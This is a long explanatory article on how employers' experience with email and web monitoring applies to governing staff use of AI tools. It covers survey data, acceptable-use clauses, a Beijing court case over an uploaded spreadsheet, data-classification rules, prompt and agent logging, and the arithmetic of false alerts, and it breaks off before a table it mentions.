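# What Workplace Internet Monitoring Teaches About Governing Employee AI Use

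## How employers came to monitor email and the web

Workplace internet monitoring, or electronic monitoring, is an employer's recording or inspection of what its staff do on its computers, network and accounts. It spread through large American companies in the late 1990s, soon after email and web access did. Written rules, software that blocks or records, notices to staff and disciplinary procedures came with it, and eventually a body of court decisions. Employers now have a similar problem with chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and their existing rules and software are the obvious place to start. How well these suit AI use depends partly on what employers built them for.

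### Why employers began to monitor

The share of employed American adults who used email or the internet at work rose from about 18% in 1998 to almost 42% in 2001, according to *Employee Privacy* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Employers learned that these systems kept evidence. In 1995 the oil company Chevron paid $2.2 million to settle sexual harassment claims by four women it employed as computer specialists, according to the Associated Press article *Chevron Strikes Deal To Settle Sex Bias Lawsuit*. The women's lawyers had found a message on Chevron's mail server that listed jokes about why beer is better than women. Pincus Hartman (1998), in *Ethics*, argued that a company that monitored its email might have anticipated the problem.

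The worry was reasonable. An employee who keeps seeing offensive material on a colleague's screen can accuse the employer of maintaining a hostile work environment, and this was among the reasons for monitoring that companies gave in a 2001 survey covered in PLANSPONSOR's *Employer Surveillance Increases*. Another survey from the same year, of 435 American employers, put numbers on the fear. Courts had ordered 9.4% of companies to produce employee email, and 8.3% had fought harassment or discrimination claims that arose from email or internet use. Of the 435, 61.6% monitored, and 68.3% of those gave legal liability as their main reason, according to Out-Law News' *Most US employers monitor e-mail and web use due to lawsuit fear* (2001). By 2005 one employer in five had received a subpoena for its email, as Amble (2005) reported in *Ever get the feeling you're being watched?*

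Lost time was the more everyday complaint. Researchers later called personal internet use during working time cyberloafing. *E-Monitoring in the Workplace* (Nord, McCubbins and Nord, 2006) cited a poll in which 62% of workers went online at work for personal reasons at least once a day, and about 20% did so ten times or more. Bandwidth mattered too, because private downloads and business traffic shared one connection. Some of the companies GAO interviewed kept email and web records simply to track the load on their systems or find network faults.

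Employers also monitored to guard against leaks and viruses. In a survey by the research firm IDC in the autumn of 2001, 48% of employers who monitored said they wanted to protect against viruses and loss of information, and only 21% named legal liability, according to Workforce, a human resources magazine. This ranking is quite different from that of the 435-employer survey. IDC combined two large worries, viruses and information loss, in a single answer and reached different employers, which may explain some of the difference. Neither ranking is solid enough to settle which motive came first. Some employers had little choice, because US securities rules required brokerages to monitor their brokers' communications with the public, including email.

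Schulman (2001), in *The Extent of Systematic Monitoring of Employee E-mail and Internet Use*, offered a less flattering explanation, that monitoring was cheap. Schulman, chief researcher on workplace surveillance at the Privacy Foundation, worked from the revenues of monitoring software vendors, which averaged about $5.25 a year for each monitored employee. The US Army had bought 200,000 licences for $1.8 million, or $9 a head including hardware. Schulman argued that employers had as much reason to worry about misuse of the telephone, yet outside call centres they monitored calls far less. Price explains well why employers recorded everybody instead of only those they suspected, but it is a weaker explanation of why they wanted the records at all.

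### Policies, filters and monitoring software

An acceptable use policy is an employer's written rules on what staff may and may not do with its computers, network, accounts and tools. All 14 of the large companies GAO studied had one. These policies typically also reserve the company's right to monitor use and warn of penalties. They need not forbid private use. In the survey of 435 employers, 39.3% let staff use office email without restriction, but only 11.7% did the same for the web. By 2005, 84% of surveyed companies had rules on personal email and 81% on personal web use, according to Government Technology's *Companies Starting to Use Technology to Watch Employees*.

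A web filter is software that blocks certain sites, usually by category. *The Latest on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* (2019), the American Management Association's later posting of its 2007 results, reports that employers who used filters were most concerned about sexual content (96%), followed by games (61%) and social networks (50%), with shopping and sports lower. A filter can block a page without recording the attempt. Schulman therefore counted only recording as monitoring, and reduced the customer total of one leading filter vendor, Websense, because only 70% of its customers installed the module that produced reports.

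By 2006, according to Nord and colleagues, employers could buy software that captured every keystroke, showed an administrator an employee's screen in real time, took screenshots at set intervals and logged all internet activity, while staying hidden from the employee. Three of the companies GAO reviewed also ran software that searched email for chosen words and saved the matches in a file for officials to read. Today's data loss prevention (DLP) software similarly scans outgoing text and files for sensitive material, then warns the sender, blocks the transfer or records it.

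All 14 companies that GAO interviewed stored email and records of web visits. Eight read them only after a complaint or other sign of misconduct, and one of these said it wanted an atmosphere of trust. The other six routinely searched or sampled the records. The number of companies that monitored employees is therefore 14 if storing records counts as monitoring, and six if only routine review does.

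Other terms come from law and research. American policies usually tell staff that they have no expectation of privacy, a reference to the test in United States law of whether a person could reasonably expect a communication to stay private. European law applies proportionality, the requirement that monitoring serve a legitimate aim and intrude no more than that aim needs. The ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, similarly tells employers to use the least intrusive means that will serve their purpose. In Germany a works council, the body employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination, meaning it can agree to or refuse certain measures before the employer adopts them. Researchers who study whether policies and monitoring change conduct speak of deterrence, the idea that people break a rule less when they expect detection and punishment to be likely, severe or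 quick. They also study neutralization, the excuses people use to justify breaking a rule they accept, such as "nobody is harmed".

### How many employers monitor

The most quoted figures come from the American Management Association (AMA), a business training organisation. It polled companies on its own from the late 1990s, and from 2001 it also ran polls with the ePolicy Institute, whose director, Nancy Flynn, wrote handbooks on email rules and advised employers to adopt such rules. The Los Angeles Times reported the 1999 results in *More Firms Are Monitoring Workers Electronically, Poll Says*.

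| Year | Who answered | Monitor web use | Check or review email | Block websites | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1,050 AMA members | not asked | 27% | no figure | Los Angeles Times |
| 2001 | 1,627 large and mid-sized firms | 62.8% | 46.5% | 40% | Nord and colleagues; PLANSPONSOR |
| 2001, with ePolicy Institute | 435 employers | 61.6% (email and web together) | | no figure | Out-Law News |
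| 2005, with ePolicy Institute | 526 companies | 76% | 55% | 65% | Government Technology; Amble |
| 2007, with ePolicy Institute | 304 companies | 66% | 43% | 65% | American Management Association |

The rise up to 2005 is steep, and monitoring probably did increase. The fall in 2007 is harder to interpret. Chance would not easily produce a ten-point drop in samples of this size, but a different mix of companies could. More than half of the 2007 respondents had 500 employees or fewer, and small firms monitor less than large ones.

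None of these samples represents American employers in general. The AMA acknowledged in 2001 that its sample mirrored its own members and clients, who employed about a quarter of the workforce, and that smaller firms predominate in the economy as a whole. GAO noted that some surveys of this kind also had low response rates. Flynn's institute had a stake in the subject looking urgent.

Schulman criticized a different weakness in the AMA's figures. The AMA's best-known claim from 2001 was that 77.7% of major US firms recorded and reviewed their employees' communications and activities. Schulman estimated that in the same year 14 million Americans, 35% of those who regularly used email or the internet at work, were under continuous monitoring. Both figures could be true, because the AMA counted firms rather than people. It also included telephone and video recording, and firms that made only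 occasional spot checks, as most of its respondents did. Schulman counted only employees whose employers used commercial software to monitor their email or web use continuously. The 35% counts employees twice if both their email and web use were monitored. Schulman estimated that correcting for this might lower the share to 26%, but still thought the total was too low because it left out employers who had built their own tools.

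Recent figures are still inconsistent. GAO returned to the subject in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) and concluded that monitoring had become more widespread as remote work grew and the range of tools expanded. The UK government opened a consultation in July 2026 on whether the law should do more about monitoring. Its *Make Work Pay* (2026) put the share of employers who monitored at one in five in 2023 and one in three in 2025, but noted that estimates ranged from 20% to 85%.

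Monitoring may well have grown between 2023 and 2025, but the two polls cannot show it because they asked different groups. In the 2023 poll, commissioned by the ICO, 19% of 1,012 British adults believed that a current or former employer had monitored them. People who do not know about monitoring cannot report it, and some of those polled may never have worked at a computer. For the 2025 poll, the Chartered Management Institute, a professional body, asked more than 900 managers. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports that 36% said their organisation monitored the online activity of on-site staff, 32% that of hybrid staff and 30% that of remote staff. About a third of the managers did not know what their organisation tracked, according to The Guardian's *A third of UK firms using 'bossware' to monitor workers' activity* (2025), so roughly half of those who could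 answer said yes.

The 85% figure comes from a different source, ExpressVPN (2025), which sells software that hides its customers' internet traffic. It surveyed 1,000 employers and 1,000 employees and counted every employer that admitted to any form of online monitoring. Only 45% of the employees suspected that they had been monitored, as TechRadar reported in *85% of UK employers admit to spying on their employees*. The two groups may not have come from the same firms, but the gap suggests how much an estimate depends on who answers the question. Narrower wording produces a lower figure. In *Monitoring measures*, from CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, 28% of respondents reported that their organisation used task or time tracking software, or checked saved work, to follow the productivity of people working at home.

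### What changed when staff began to use AI tools

Companies that sell monitoring software have already added AI to what they track. The Guardian described one provider that offers employers reports on the use of "unapproved AI or social media". A web filter can treat the two alike because both are sites it can block, but employees do different things on them.

A prompt is the text, files or images that a person gives an AI tool. In an ordinary week, one employee's prompts might include a draft of an awkward letter, a client's file to summarize, and a late-evening question about whether to resign. A basic record of web visits would show only which site the employee opened and when. Prompts often contain more detail than emails, because people tend to give the tool all the background it needs to answer well. A prompt log is a stored record of prompts, and usually of the tool's replies, tied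 to a user account. Usage metadata shows only who used which tool, when and how much.

Email between colleagues could stay on the employer's own server, but a prompt to a commercial chatbot goes to the company that runs it, which may keep it. Employees could already send material outside by pasting a document into a web-based service such as Hotmail, and Schulman remarked in 2001 that such services were blurring the line between email and web use. Staff did this only occasionally, but they have to send material to an outside company whenever they use a commercial chatbot.

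In 2007, nearly all the sites that worried employers were ones people visited instead of working. Employees who open an AI tool usually want to finish a task, and their employer may welcome the result but object to how they got it. This makes shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools for work, awkward to forbid, because unlike a ban on cyberloafing, a ban on these tools may deprive staff of help with their jobs. The usual remedy is an approved tool, an AI service that the employer has licensed or expressly allowed for work.

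Whether an employee's use of a given AI tool is approved often depends on the account. A personal account is an agreement between the provider and one individual. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The same default applies to the free version and the paid Plus and Pro subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may keep an individual's new chats for up to five years if the individual allows training, or 30 days if not, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*.

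On a company account, the customer is the employer. OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans by default and treats that data as the organisation's property, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The organisation also gets controls that an individual employee does not have. ChatGPT Enterprise normally keeps chats until the user deletes them, but OpenAI tells customers that the workspace owner can set a different period of at least 90 days. Anthropic also treats business and consumer accounts differently. The July 2026 changes to its privacy policy, which deal partly with Claude's growing ability to carry out long tasks and work with other companies' apps, apply only to consumer accounts, not to its Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

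Moving staff from personal to company accounts keeps client files out of the provider's training data by default and lets the employer decide how long conversations are kept. But the employee's question about whether to resign, which was between the employee and the provider in a personal account, is now in a workspace the employer controls.

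## What a written policy must say to be enforceable

Employees learn who controls a company AI workspace, and what they may put into it, mainly from the employer's written rules, and the employer needs those same rules to discipline anyone over how they use it. *Internet Access Practices and Employee Attitudes toward Internet Usage Policy Implementation* (Simbulan, 2004), a study of Philippine banks, lists three purposes for an acceptable use policy, which are to teach staff what could harm the organisation, to give legal notice of forbidden conduct and its penalties, and to protect the organisation from liability. These purposes conflict more than they seem to, because a company worried about liability wants wording broad enough to cover whatever goes wrong, and broad wording teaches staff little about what to do.

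### The usual clauses

For its 2002 study of 14 large companies, GAO drew up a list of seven elements that lawyers, privacy advocates and consultants thought a policy should contain. The companies covered most of them. All 14 had specific rules on allowed uses, sensitive information and discipline, but only nine were specific about monitoring and seven about privacy.

A policy normally starts with its scope, meaning the people and equipment it covers. Cox, Goette and Young (2005), in *Workplace Surveillance and Employee Privacy*, advised employers to apply the rules at every level. A recent example was Boeing, whose chief executive had resigned after a tip-off that included an extract from a sexually explicit email to a colleague. Older policies often defined scope by equipment. One company in the GAO study claimed the right to monitor "any system resource utilized at its facilities", which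 leaves out an employee who pastes a client's letter into ChatGPT on a phone at home. A template for British councils from Socitm, an association for public sector technology staff, closes this gap by covering personal devices used for work, and also covers contractors, suppliers and elected councillors.

The clause on personal use can be exact or loose. One employer allowed less than 30 minutes of internet use a day and required a supervisor's advance approval for more. Cox and colleagues preferred that employers tolerate some personal use, as they do with phone calls, but forbid shopping and games during working hours.

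Policies get wordy when they describe forbidden content. All eight policies that GAO's staff read banned offensive material, and seven used some form of the word "harass", but no two used the same wording. One company banned material that was "inappropriate, fraudulent, harassing, embarrassing, profane, obscene" and listed several more adjectives.

A confidentiality clause tells staff how to handle the company's private information. It usually appears with an ownership clause, which says that everything staff create or store on company systems belongs to the company. The experts GAO consulted thought the most important parts of a policy were the ownership clause and the warning that staff should expect no privacy. An employer can enforce an ownership clause fairly easily on its own mail server, but hardly at all on an employee's personal chatbot account.

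Companies' notices of monitoring varied widely. One company told staff that their communications were "subject to review, monitoring, and recording at any time without notice or permission". Another, which stored records but did not routinely read them, said only that it collected data and reserved the right to review it. Some American states require notice by statute, but staff may still miss it. Of the 182 bank employees who answered Simbulan's questionnaire in 2003, 27% did not know whether their employer monitored their internet use.

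Sanctions clauses typically allow any penalty up to dismissal and legal action but don't specify which breach leads to which penalty. The companies GAO interviewed said that only the most flagrant or repeated violations led to dismissal, but employees could not have learned that from the text.

The last element is a signed acknowledgement, in which employees confirm that they have read and accept the policy. Twelve of the 14 companies in the GAO study had one, and ten made staff acknowledge a message about the rules before logging in each day. PLANSPONSOR's *E-mail Trails Lead To Employer Trials* reports that only 50.6% of employers in a 2001 survey of 435 required written acknowledgement. The article lists this figure among those for employers that monitored, so the share among all employers was probably lower. FMLink's *Survey shows risks of workplace computer use* (2001) reports that 86.9%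 of the monitoring employers had a written email policy, but only 23.9% of companies had any training on the subject. A signature proves that an employee received the policy, but it is weak evidence that the employee understood it, especially if the policy does not mention what the employee went on to do.

### Bans, vague words and contradictory managers

*Acceptable Internet Use Policy*, a 2002 article in *Communications of the ACM*, compared policies from internet service providers, educational institutions, and a mixed group of companies, government offices, nonprofits and libraries. Every service provider and every organisation in the mixed group addressed email abuse, as did 12 of the 14 educational institutions. Their other priorities differed. Service providers cared most about hacking and about floods of messages to online discussion groups. The mixed group put the most weight on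 leisure surfing, which universities had less reason to forbid. The comparison is limited as evidence about workplaces because the service providers wrote their policies for paying subscribers, not staff.

None of the policies covered the full range of abuses, and most were neither formally worded nor legally sound. The article therefore advised employers to address every abuse in writing, to remove "gray areas" that an employee could exploit. This advice is sensible, but a list of known abuses cannot include abuses of tools that nobody has invented yet.

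The article also recommended that employers restrict their systems to business use, but its own evidence undermined that advice. It cited a survey in which 68% of respondents wanted access to personal sites during breaks or before and after work, and it argued that people with long hours have to do some errands from their desks. An employer who bans all personal use should therefore expect staff to break the ban, and will then have trouble punishing one person for something their colleagues also do. Simbulan cited a 2002 survey of 224 organisations in which nearly 83% had usage policies and more than 60% had disciplined someone for inappropriate use, but nearly half were unconcerned about the problem or had done very little to enforce their rules. Some governments have now given up on bans for AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools*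 recommends that agencies allow access by default and use upload blockers and warning screens to limit what staff enter.

A vague rule against "inappropriate" use is almost circular, since staff read the policy to find out what is appropriate. Words such as "embarrassing" or "unethical" leave the decision to whichever manager reads the message afterwards. Lawyers have reason to like such words because they give the company room to act. But the experts in the GAO study wanted specific prohibitions to limit the company's liability, and stressed that employees must understand how the company defines inappropriate use.

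Managers can also undermine a clear written policy. At the utility American Electric Power, department managers set their own rules on email and web use, according to Datamation's *Employee Abuse of Internet Rampant*. Those differences were at least open, whereas the food company Pillsbury broke its own assurances. It told staff that their email was confidential and that it would not use messages as grounds for dismissal, then intercepted an employee's messages to a supervisor and dismissed the employee. The court upheld the dismissal in 1996, as Cox and colleagues recount. Contradicting itself did not hurt Pillsbury, but it did hurt a Chinese employer thirty years later.

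### The Beijing spreadsheet case

On 13 October 2026, the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing disclosed its ruling on a dismissal over AI use. China National Radio covered it the same day in 中国之声's *员工借助AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院：系合理使用，不构成违规* (2026). The employee, called Ms Wu in the reports, was an in-house lawyer who handled compliance checks and risk at an insurance company. She had signed several confidentiality agreements and attended information security training.

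In July 2024 Wu, who worked for an insurer, uploaded a spreadsheet to an outside AI platform to help her analyse the data and make slides. She had compiled the spreadsheet herself from problems raised in the company's audits. A month later the insurer dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules and withheld that month's performance pay and her annual bonus, as state television reported in 央视新闻's *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026).

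The insurer argued that a compliance lawyer owed a stricter duty of confidentiality than ordinary staff. It added that the upload had created a serious risk of a leak, because the platform collected and kept users' data to improve its models. Wu replied that her department head and direct manager had repeatedly recommended the tool. She also said that she had reworked the data, that nothing had leaked, and that the company had never banned outside AI tools or trained anyone to use them. An arbitration commission cancelled the dismissal and ordered the company to keep her on. Neither side accepted the award, and the case went to court.

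The court ruled for Wu on intent, the rules and the evidence. The insurer's own regulations penalised only deliberate violations, and Wu had meant to do her job better. Her managers' encouragement also counted in her favour on intent, although they seem to have recommended the tool in general and not the upload of this file. None of the insurer's confidentiality rules forbade using outside AI tools for work, and it had not told staff of the risks. The court held that the insurer could not decide on its own, after the fact, that she had broken its rules.

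The insurer also failed to prove that the file was confidential or that the upload had done any harm. According to 胡 (2026), in *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*, Wu had access to the material as part of her job, and the presiding judge, Chai Xu, told the newspaper China Youth Daily that the spreadsheet summarised possible problems in a few words each, without details. The platform's general terms on keeping data were not enough to show a serious breach. The court cancelled the dismissal, restored Wu's contract and awarded her a little over 46,000 yuan. The insurer appealed and lost, and the judgment is final.

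Under Chai, a written ban on AI is not enough to justify dismissing an employee for a serious breach. The employer must show fault by the employee, violation of a clear rule, and actual harm or a major risk. A ban would have supplied the clear rule and made intent easier to prove, but the insurer would still have had to show why a brief summary of audit problems mattered. Its rules also covered only deliberate leaks, which made its task harder. A lighter penalty for careless uploads would have given it an option short of dismissal.

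The ruling does not give employees much licence either. According to 陈 (2026), in *员工使用外部AI工具辅助办公遭辞退，法官提示*, the judge's statement that reasonable AI use breaks no rule applied where there was no malice, no real risk of a leak and no loss to the company. A lawyer who uploaded customers' medical claims would probably fail the second condition. The court advised employers to stop relying on blanket bans and after-the-fact punishment, and to list the data that staff must not upload, write rules for AI tools and train people regularly.

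### What an AI policy has to add

An AI policy has to name tools, and often the account or setting as well, whereas an email policy could treat all email alike because the employer usually ran the system. Australia's Department of Finance does this in staff guidance from March and April 2026, released under freedom of information law. Which tool staff may use depends on how sensitive the information is, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

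| Tool | What staff may enter | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Unofficial information, and official information that is not sensitive | No personal information |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | The same | The same |
| Full Copilot licence in "web mode" | Nothing personal, sensitive, classified or protected | None beyond that limit |
| Full Copilot licence in "work mode" | Sensitive and protected information as well | A registered use case, and privacy checks for personal information |

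Three of the four rows are for products called Copilot, and two are for the same licence. A rule that simply allowed "Copilot" would therefore let staff put protected files into the wrong setting. The distinction makes sense, since work mode runs inside the department's own systems, but staff have to notice which mode they are in.

North Carolina's state government wrote a narrower policy for tools that the state has not licensed. The NC Department of Information Technology's *Use of Publicly Available Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires employees to register with their state email address, so that the state can meet its record-keeping duties, and forbids them to share a login. An account registered with a work address is still a consumer account, so the state treats anything employees enter as a public release and allows them to enter only information that is already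 public.

The rules depend mostly on how the policy classifies data. North Carolina has four classes: public, internal, confidential and restricted. It gives examples of each, which is far more useful than the word "confidential" alone. Published job advertisements are public, staff schedules internal, personnel records confidential and tax information restricted. Some of the results are awkward. A final press release is public but a draft is internal, so an employee may not ask a public chatbot to improve a press release until the agency has issued it. The table lists source code as confidential, and staff may never enter confidential data. Another clause allows them to enter existing state code if the agency's chief information officer and security liaison approve, so the two rules conflict.

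Policies may also need frequent updates. The University of Georgia approved its guidance, UGA (2025), in early 2025 and revised it in August 2026 to specify categories of data security and align it with the university's AI policy.

Rules about which classes of data staff may enter into an AI tool do not limit what they use it for. A manager could rank job applicants by giving a chatbot only public profiles. Some policies therefore now regulate tasks too. The Canadian University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) lists permitted and unauthorised uses, with separate guidance on hiring, coding and research. The university's 2024 guideline covered only security risks.

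Employers also have to address the AI tool's output. An email policy didn't need to tell staff to check that their own messages were true, but an AI tool can produce a confidently worded error that an employee then signs. Staff at Australia's Department of Finance must check the accuracy of AI output and remain accountable for their decisions, according to *Australian Department of Finance Releases New Guidance on the Responsible Use* (2026), from the records management association RIMPA.

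Disclosure rules are harder to draft. Finance requires staff to disclose AI use when it significantly influences a decision, when no subject expert has checked the content, when law or ethics demand it, or when readers could mistake the content for human work. It exempts routine drafting that a staff member has reviewed and approved. A routine letter drafted with Copilot, then reviewed and approved, would be exempt, but a reader could easily mistake it for human work, so it would also require disclosure.

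Older policy wording is least suited to agents, which are AI tools that carry out tasks on their own. Email rules are written for a person who chooses the text and presses send, but an agent with access to an employee's mailbox may open files the employee never looked at and send messages the employee never read. Guelph's guideline has a section on agents, but North Carolina's policy does not mention them. It defines sharing data as submitting, uploading or otherwise entering it, so it is unclear whether an employee "enters" a document that an agent finds in a folder. The state's rule against downloading AI tools onto its devices without special approval will keep out some agents, but not those that run in a browser. A clause on agents would need to name the systems they may open, the actions a person must approve first, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and who is responsible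 for the result.

### One clause rewritten

A typical older clause might read, "Employees must not send confidential information outside the company by email." Suppose three employees at an insurer consult it before using an AI tool. A marketing assistant wants to paste in a competitor's published annual report for a summary. A compliance lawyer wants to attach a table of audit findings, with the names removed, to have it turned into slides. A team leader wants to paste in a colleague's sick note to get help with a reply.

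The clause plainly permits only the marketing assistant's prompt, because a published report is not confidential. The lawyer cannot tell whether the table is confidential without its names, or whether an upload counts as email. The team leader knows that a sick note is confidential but may reasonably think that the company's own licensed assistant is not "outside the company". A version that borrows data classes from North Carolina and the link between data and tool from the Department of Finance could read:

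> This rule covers anything you type, paste or attach to an AI tool, and anything you let the tool open. You may put published information into any tool on the company's list. You may put internal information only into the company's licensed assistant, signed in with your work account. Internal information includes drafts, plans and audit findings, even after you have removed the names. You may not put information about a person's health, pay or discipline into any AI tool unless the privacy officer has approved that use in writing. If a prompt mixes these kinds of information, the strictest limit applies. Managers may recommend a tool but may not relax this rule.

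Now the marketing assistant may use any listed tool, the lawyer must use the licensed assistant, and the team leader must write the reply without AI or ask the privacy officer first. The last line addresses the problem in Wu's case, where managers praised a tool and left her to work out what she could put into it, but the line will not help much if managers ignore it.

The new clause also works only if the company has licensed an AI assistant. North Carolina notes that most of an organisation's documents are classed as internal. Without a licensed tool, the third paragraph would forbid staff to use AI on most of what they write, and the company would be back to a ban that few people are likely to follow.

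## What web logs and prompt logs record

An employer needs records to find out whether staff follow its rules on AI tools, and what those records contain depends largely on where it collects them. It can copy messages on its mail server, log traffic between the office and the internet, run monitoring software on each work computer, or get the conversations in its company accounts from the AI provider.

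### How email and web monitoring works

Email is the easiest to record because it passes through a server that the employer runs or rents. As the server sends or receives each message, an archiving system saves a copy of the sender, recipients, time, subject line, text and attachments in a separate store. Employees cannot reach the archive, so deleting a message from their mailbox does not remove the copy.

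Web use is harder to record because the sites belong to other people. Many employers route it through a proxy, a server between the staff's browsers and the internet. When an employee requests a page, the proxy identifies them from a sign-in or from the computer's network address. It then looks up the site in a list that a filter vendor has sorted into categories such as gambling or news, and either fetches the page or refuses it. It also logs the request. A made-up log line for an AI tool is "10:42, user 3817, chatgpt.com, generative AI, allowed, 38 kilobytes sent, 6 received".

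In the late 1990s most sites did not encrypt their pages, so a proxy could log each page's full address, which often included the words an employee had typed into a search engine. Most sites now encrypt their traffic, so a proxy can usually log the site's name, the time and the volume of data, but not the page or anything the employee typed there.

An employer can see more by inspecting encrypted traffic. It installs its own digital certificate on work computers so that their browsers accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy decrypts each request, scans it, encrypts it again and sends it on. This exposes passwords and bank balances too, so employers commonly exempt banking and health sites. Some applications reject the substitute certificate, so the employer has to exempt them or do without them.

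Software on the device reads text before the browser encrypts it, so encryption does not prevent it from recording what an employee types, pastes or uploads. It still works when the employee takes the laptop home.

### What the same methods capture from AI tools

A proxy log reveals less about AI use than it once did about browsing. In 2001 a visit to a job site suggested that an employee was looking for a job, but a chatbot has the same address whatever the employee asks it. A large upload may stand out, but its size doesn't show whether the employee sent a public report or a customer database.

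DLP software fills part of this gap. Microsoft describes policies for Windows computers that warn or block employees who paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT, and an employer can let staff override the warning. The software compares the text with patterns, such as the length and check digit of a card number, then applies the employer's rule and records the match. One of Microsoft's ready-made policies covers all staff who paste or upload sensitive material to AI sites in Edge, Chrome and Firefox, and it records what they do without warning or blocking them.

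Microsoft has replaced the console that this policy came with, but its design still shows that an employer can record AI use at several levels of detail. According to Microsoft's guidance, the console listed four separate events: a visit to an AI site, the discovery of sensitive data during use, a match with a DLP rule, and the interaction itself, including the text. The default policy for scanning network traffic detected sensitive material without storing prompts, but an administrator could change a single option to capture them too. An employer could therefore go from occasional flags to full transcripts without installing anything new, and staff would be unlikely to notice.

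### What AI providers give employers

For company accounts, the provider's own stored data is a better source than the network. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can export a report on each user that includes the number of messages, the models and tools used, the first and last active days, and the user's rank by message count within the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. The report contains no message text or files. A separate feature classifies conversations by type of task across the whole workspace. Its chart by department leaves out groups with fewer than ten members, and the feature is off by default in workspaces that keep their data in the EU.

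The second view is the Compliance API, which lets an employer's archiving or DLP software automatically collect time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and memories (details that ChatGPT stores about a user between chats). OpenAI launched it with eight integrations from companies that sell DLP software or eDiscovery software, which searches stored records for lawsuits and investigations. Employees can lock a chat behind a PIN, but authorised staff can still retrieve it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*.

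According to Microsoft, the audit log for its Copilot assistant shows who used Copilot, when and in which application, and lists the files, emails and sites that Copilot opened to produce its answer. The log gives each prompt and reply an identifier but omits the text, which is recorded separately. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from Splunk, which sells log analysis software, notes that the log also omits the subject lines and bodies of emails. The log does include file names, and a name such as "redundancy list draft" reveals a good deal about what an employee was asking.

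The text of Copilot prompts and replies goes into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. Neither the employee nor an administrator is meant to open the folder directly, but compliance staff can search it. Deleting a chat may leave this copy in place, and Microsoft warns that the messages visible in an app do not accurately reflect what the organisation retains. Even when an employer sets Copilot messages to expire after one day, permanent deletion can take 16 days.

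Anthropic's audit log for Claude Enterprise similarly records events, times, network addresses and devices but excludes the titles and content of chats. The log may still record some titles, because the event Anthropic lists for renaming a chat has a field for the new name. The Primary Owner, the most senior administrator, can export the conversations separately.

### Records of what agents did

Agents need a different kind of record because one instruction can lead to dozens of actions that the employee never sees. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork can send an employer's logging system a stream of events that includes each use of a tool, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it, rejected it or had already given permission. A shared identifier links these events to the prompt that caused them, so an investigator can reconstruct everything the agent did for one request, according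 to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

Current versions leave out prompt text unless the employer turns it on, although some older versions send it by default. All versions include the user's email address, the paths of the folders the user connected, and error messages, which sometimes repeat part of a request, so even records without prompt text can contain some content.

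Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced full transcripts of agent sessions, in beta for Claude Enterprise, to close a gap in what compliance teams could see. The beta excludes some ways of using the same agents, including the web version of the programming agent Claude Code and sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An employer that uses several of these will have an incomplete record unless it adds its own logging.

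Anthropic also lets employers retrieve sessions from its add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, including emails that Claude drafted. A prompt log can therefore include an angry draft that the employee decided not to send, which a mail archive that copies messages in transit would not contain.

### Four levels of recording

These tools allow many combinations, but most amount to recording nothing, usage metadata, flagged events only, or full content. The table shows what each of these four levels would store for two prompts from one employee. The first prompt contains a client's file with a tax number, and in the second the employee asks whether to resign.

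| Level | Client's file with a tax number | Question about resigning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Usage metadata | User, tool, time and perhaps size | The same |
| Flagged events only | "Tax number found", user, time, and whether the software blocked it | Nothing, barring a false alarm |
| Full content | The file and the reply | The question and the reply |

An employer that records nothing can still block sites, and it collects no information about anyone. But it will learn of a leak only if somebody reports it or the data turns up elsewhere, and it will have no records to check the report against. That may be acceptable where staff handle only public information.

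With usage metadata, a company can find unapproved AI tools on its network and devices, or notice an account that suddenly sends a hundred times its usual volume. It can't tell whether a prompt contained a customer list, because metadata doesn't include the text. Metadata also shows work habits, such as who is still active at midnight. OpenAI's ranking of users by message count is particularly easy for a manager to misread as a measure of effort.

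A system that records only flagged events mainly captures recognisable data going to the wrong tool, and keeps no record of what most employees write. It can still flag an employee's question about their own medical test, and how much the record reveals depends on whether it includes the whole prompt or only the type of data. It also misses sensitive material that has no recognisable form. A scanner looking for card and tax numbers would probably have missed the summary of audit problems that Ms Wu uploaded in the Beijing case.

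Logging full content lets an employer investigate almost anything afterwards, including risks nobody had foreseen when the logging began. It is also by far the most intrusive level of logging, and it creates a new store of client data that an attacker could steal. Splunk cites the risk of theft as one reason for keeping prompts out of Copilot's general audit log, where an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest them.

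None of the four levels covers an employee's personal account on a personal device away from the company's network, because the provider gives the employer no access to the account and the employer has no software on the device. A personal account on a work computer is partly visible through the proxy and the DLP software, but not through the provider's company interfaces. The employer therefore has the most complete records of employees who use the approved tool, as it asked them to. A log with no unapproved use is weak evidence that none occurred.

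### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's staff send 200,000 prompts a day, of which 200 (0.1%) contain something sensitive. A scanner catches 95% of these, or 190, and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 199,800, or 1,998. Reviewers receive 2,188 alerts, of which 190, about 9%, are real. The scanner classifies 99% of all prompts correctly, but harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 999 to one, so even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alerts than real ones.

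Catching all 200 sensitive prompts would raise the share of real alerts only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more, as the table shows. The table's review times are based on an assumed three minutes per alert.

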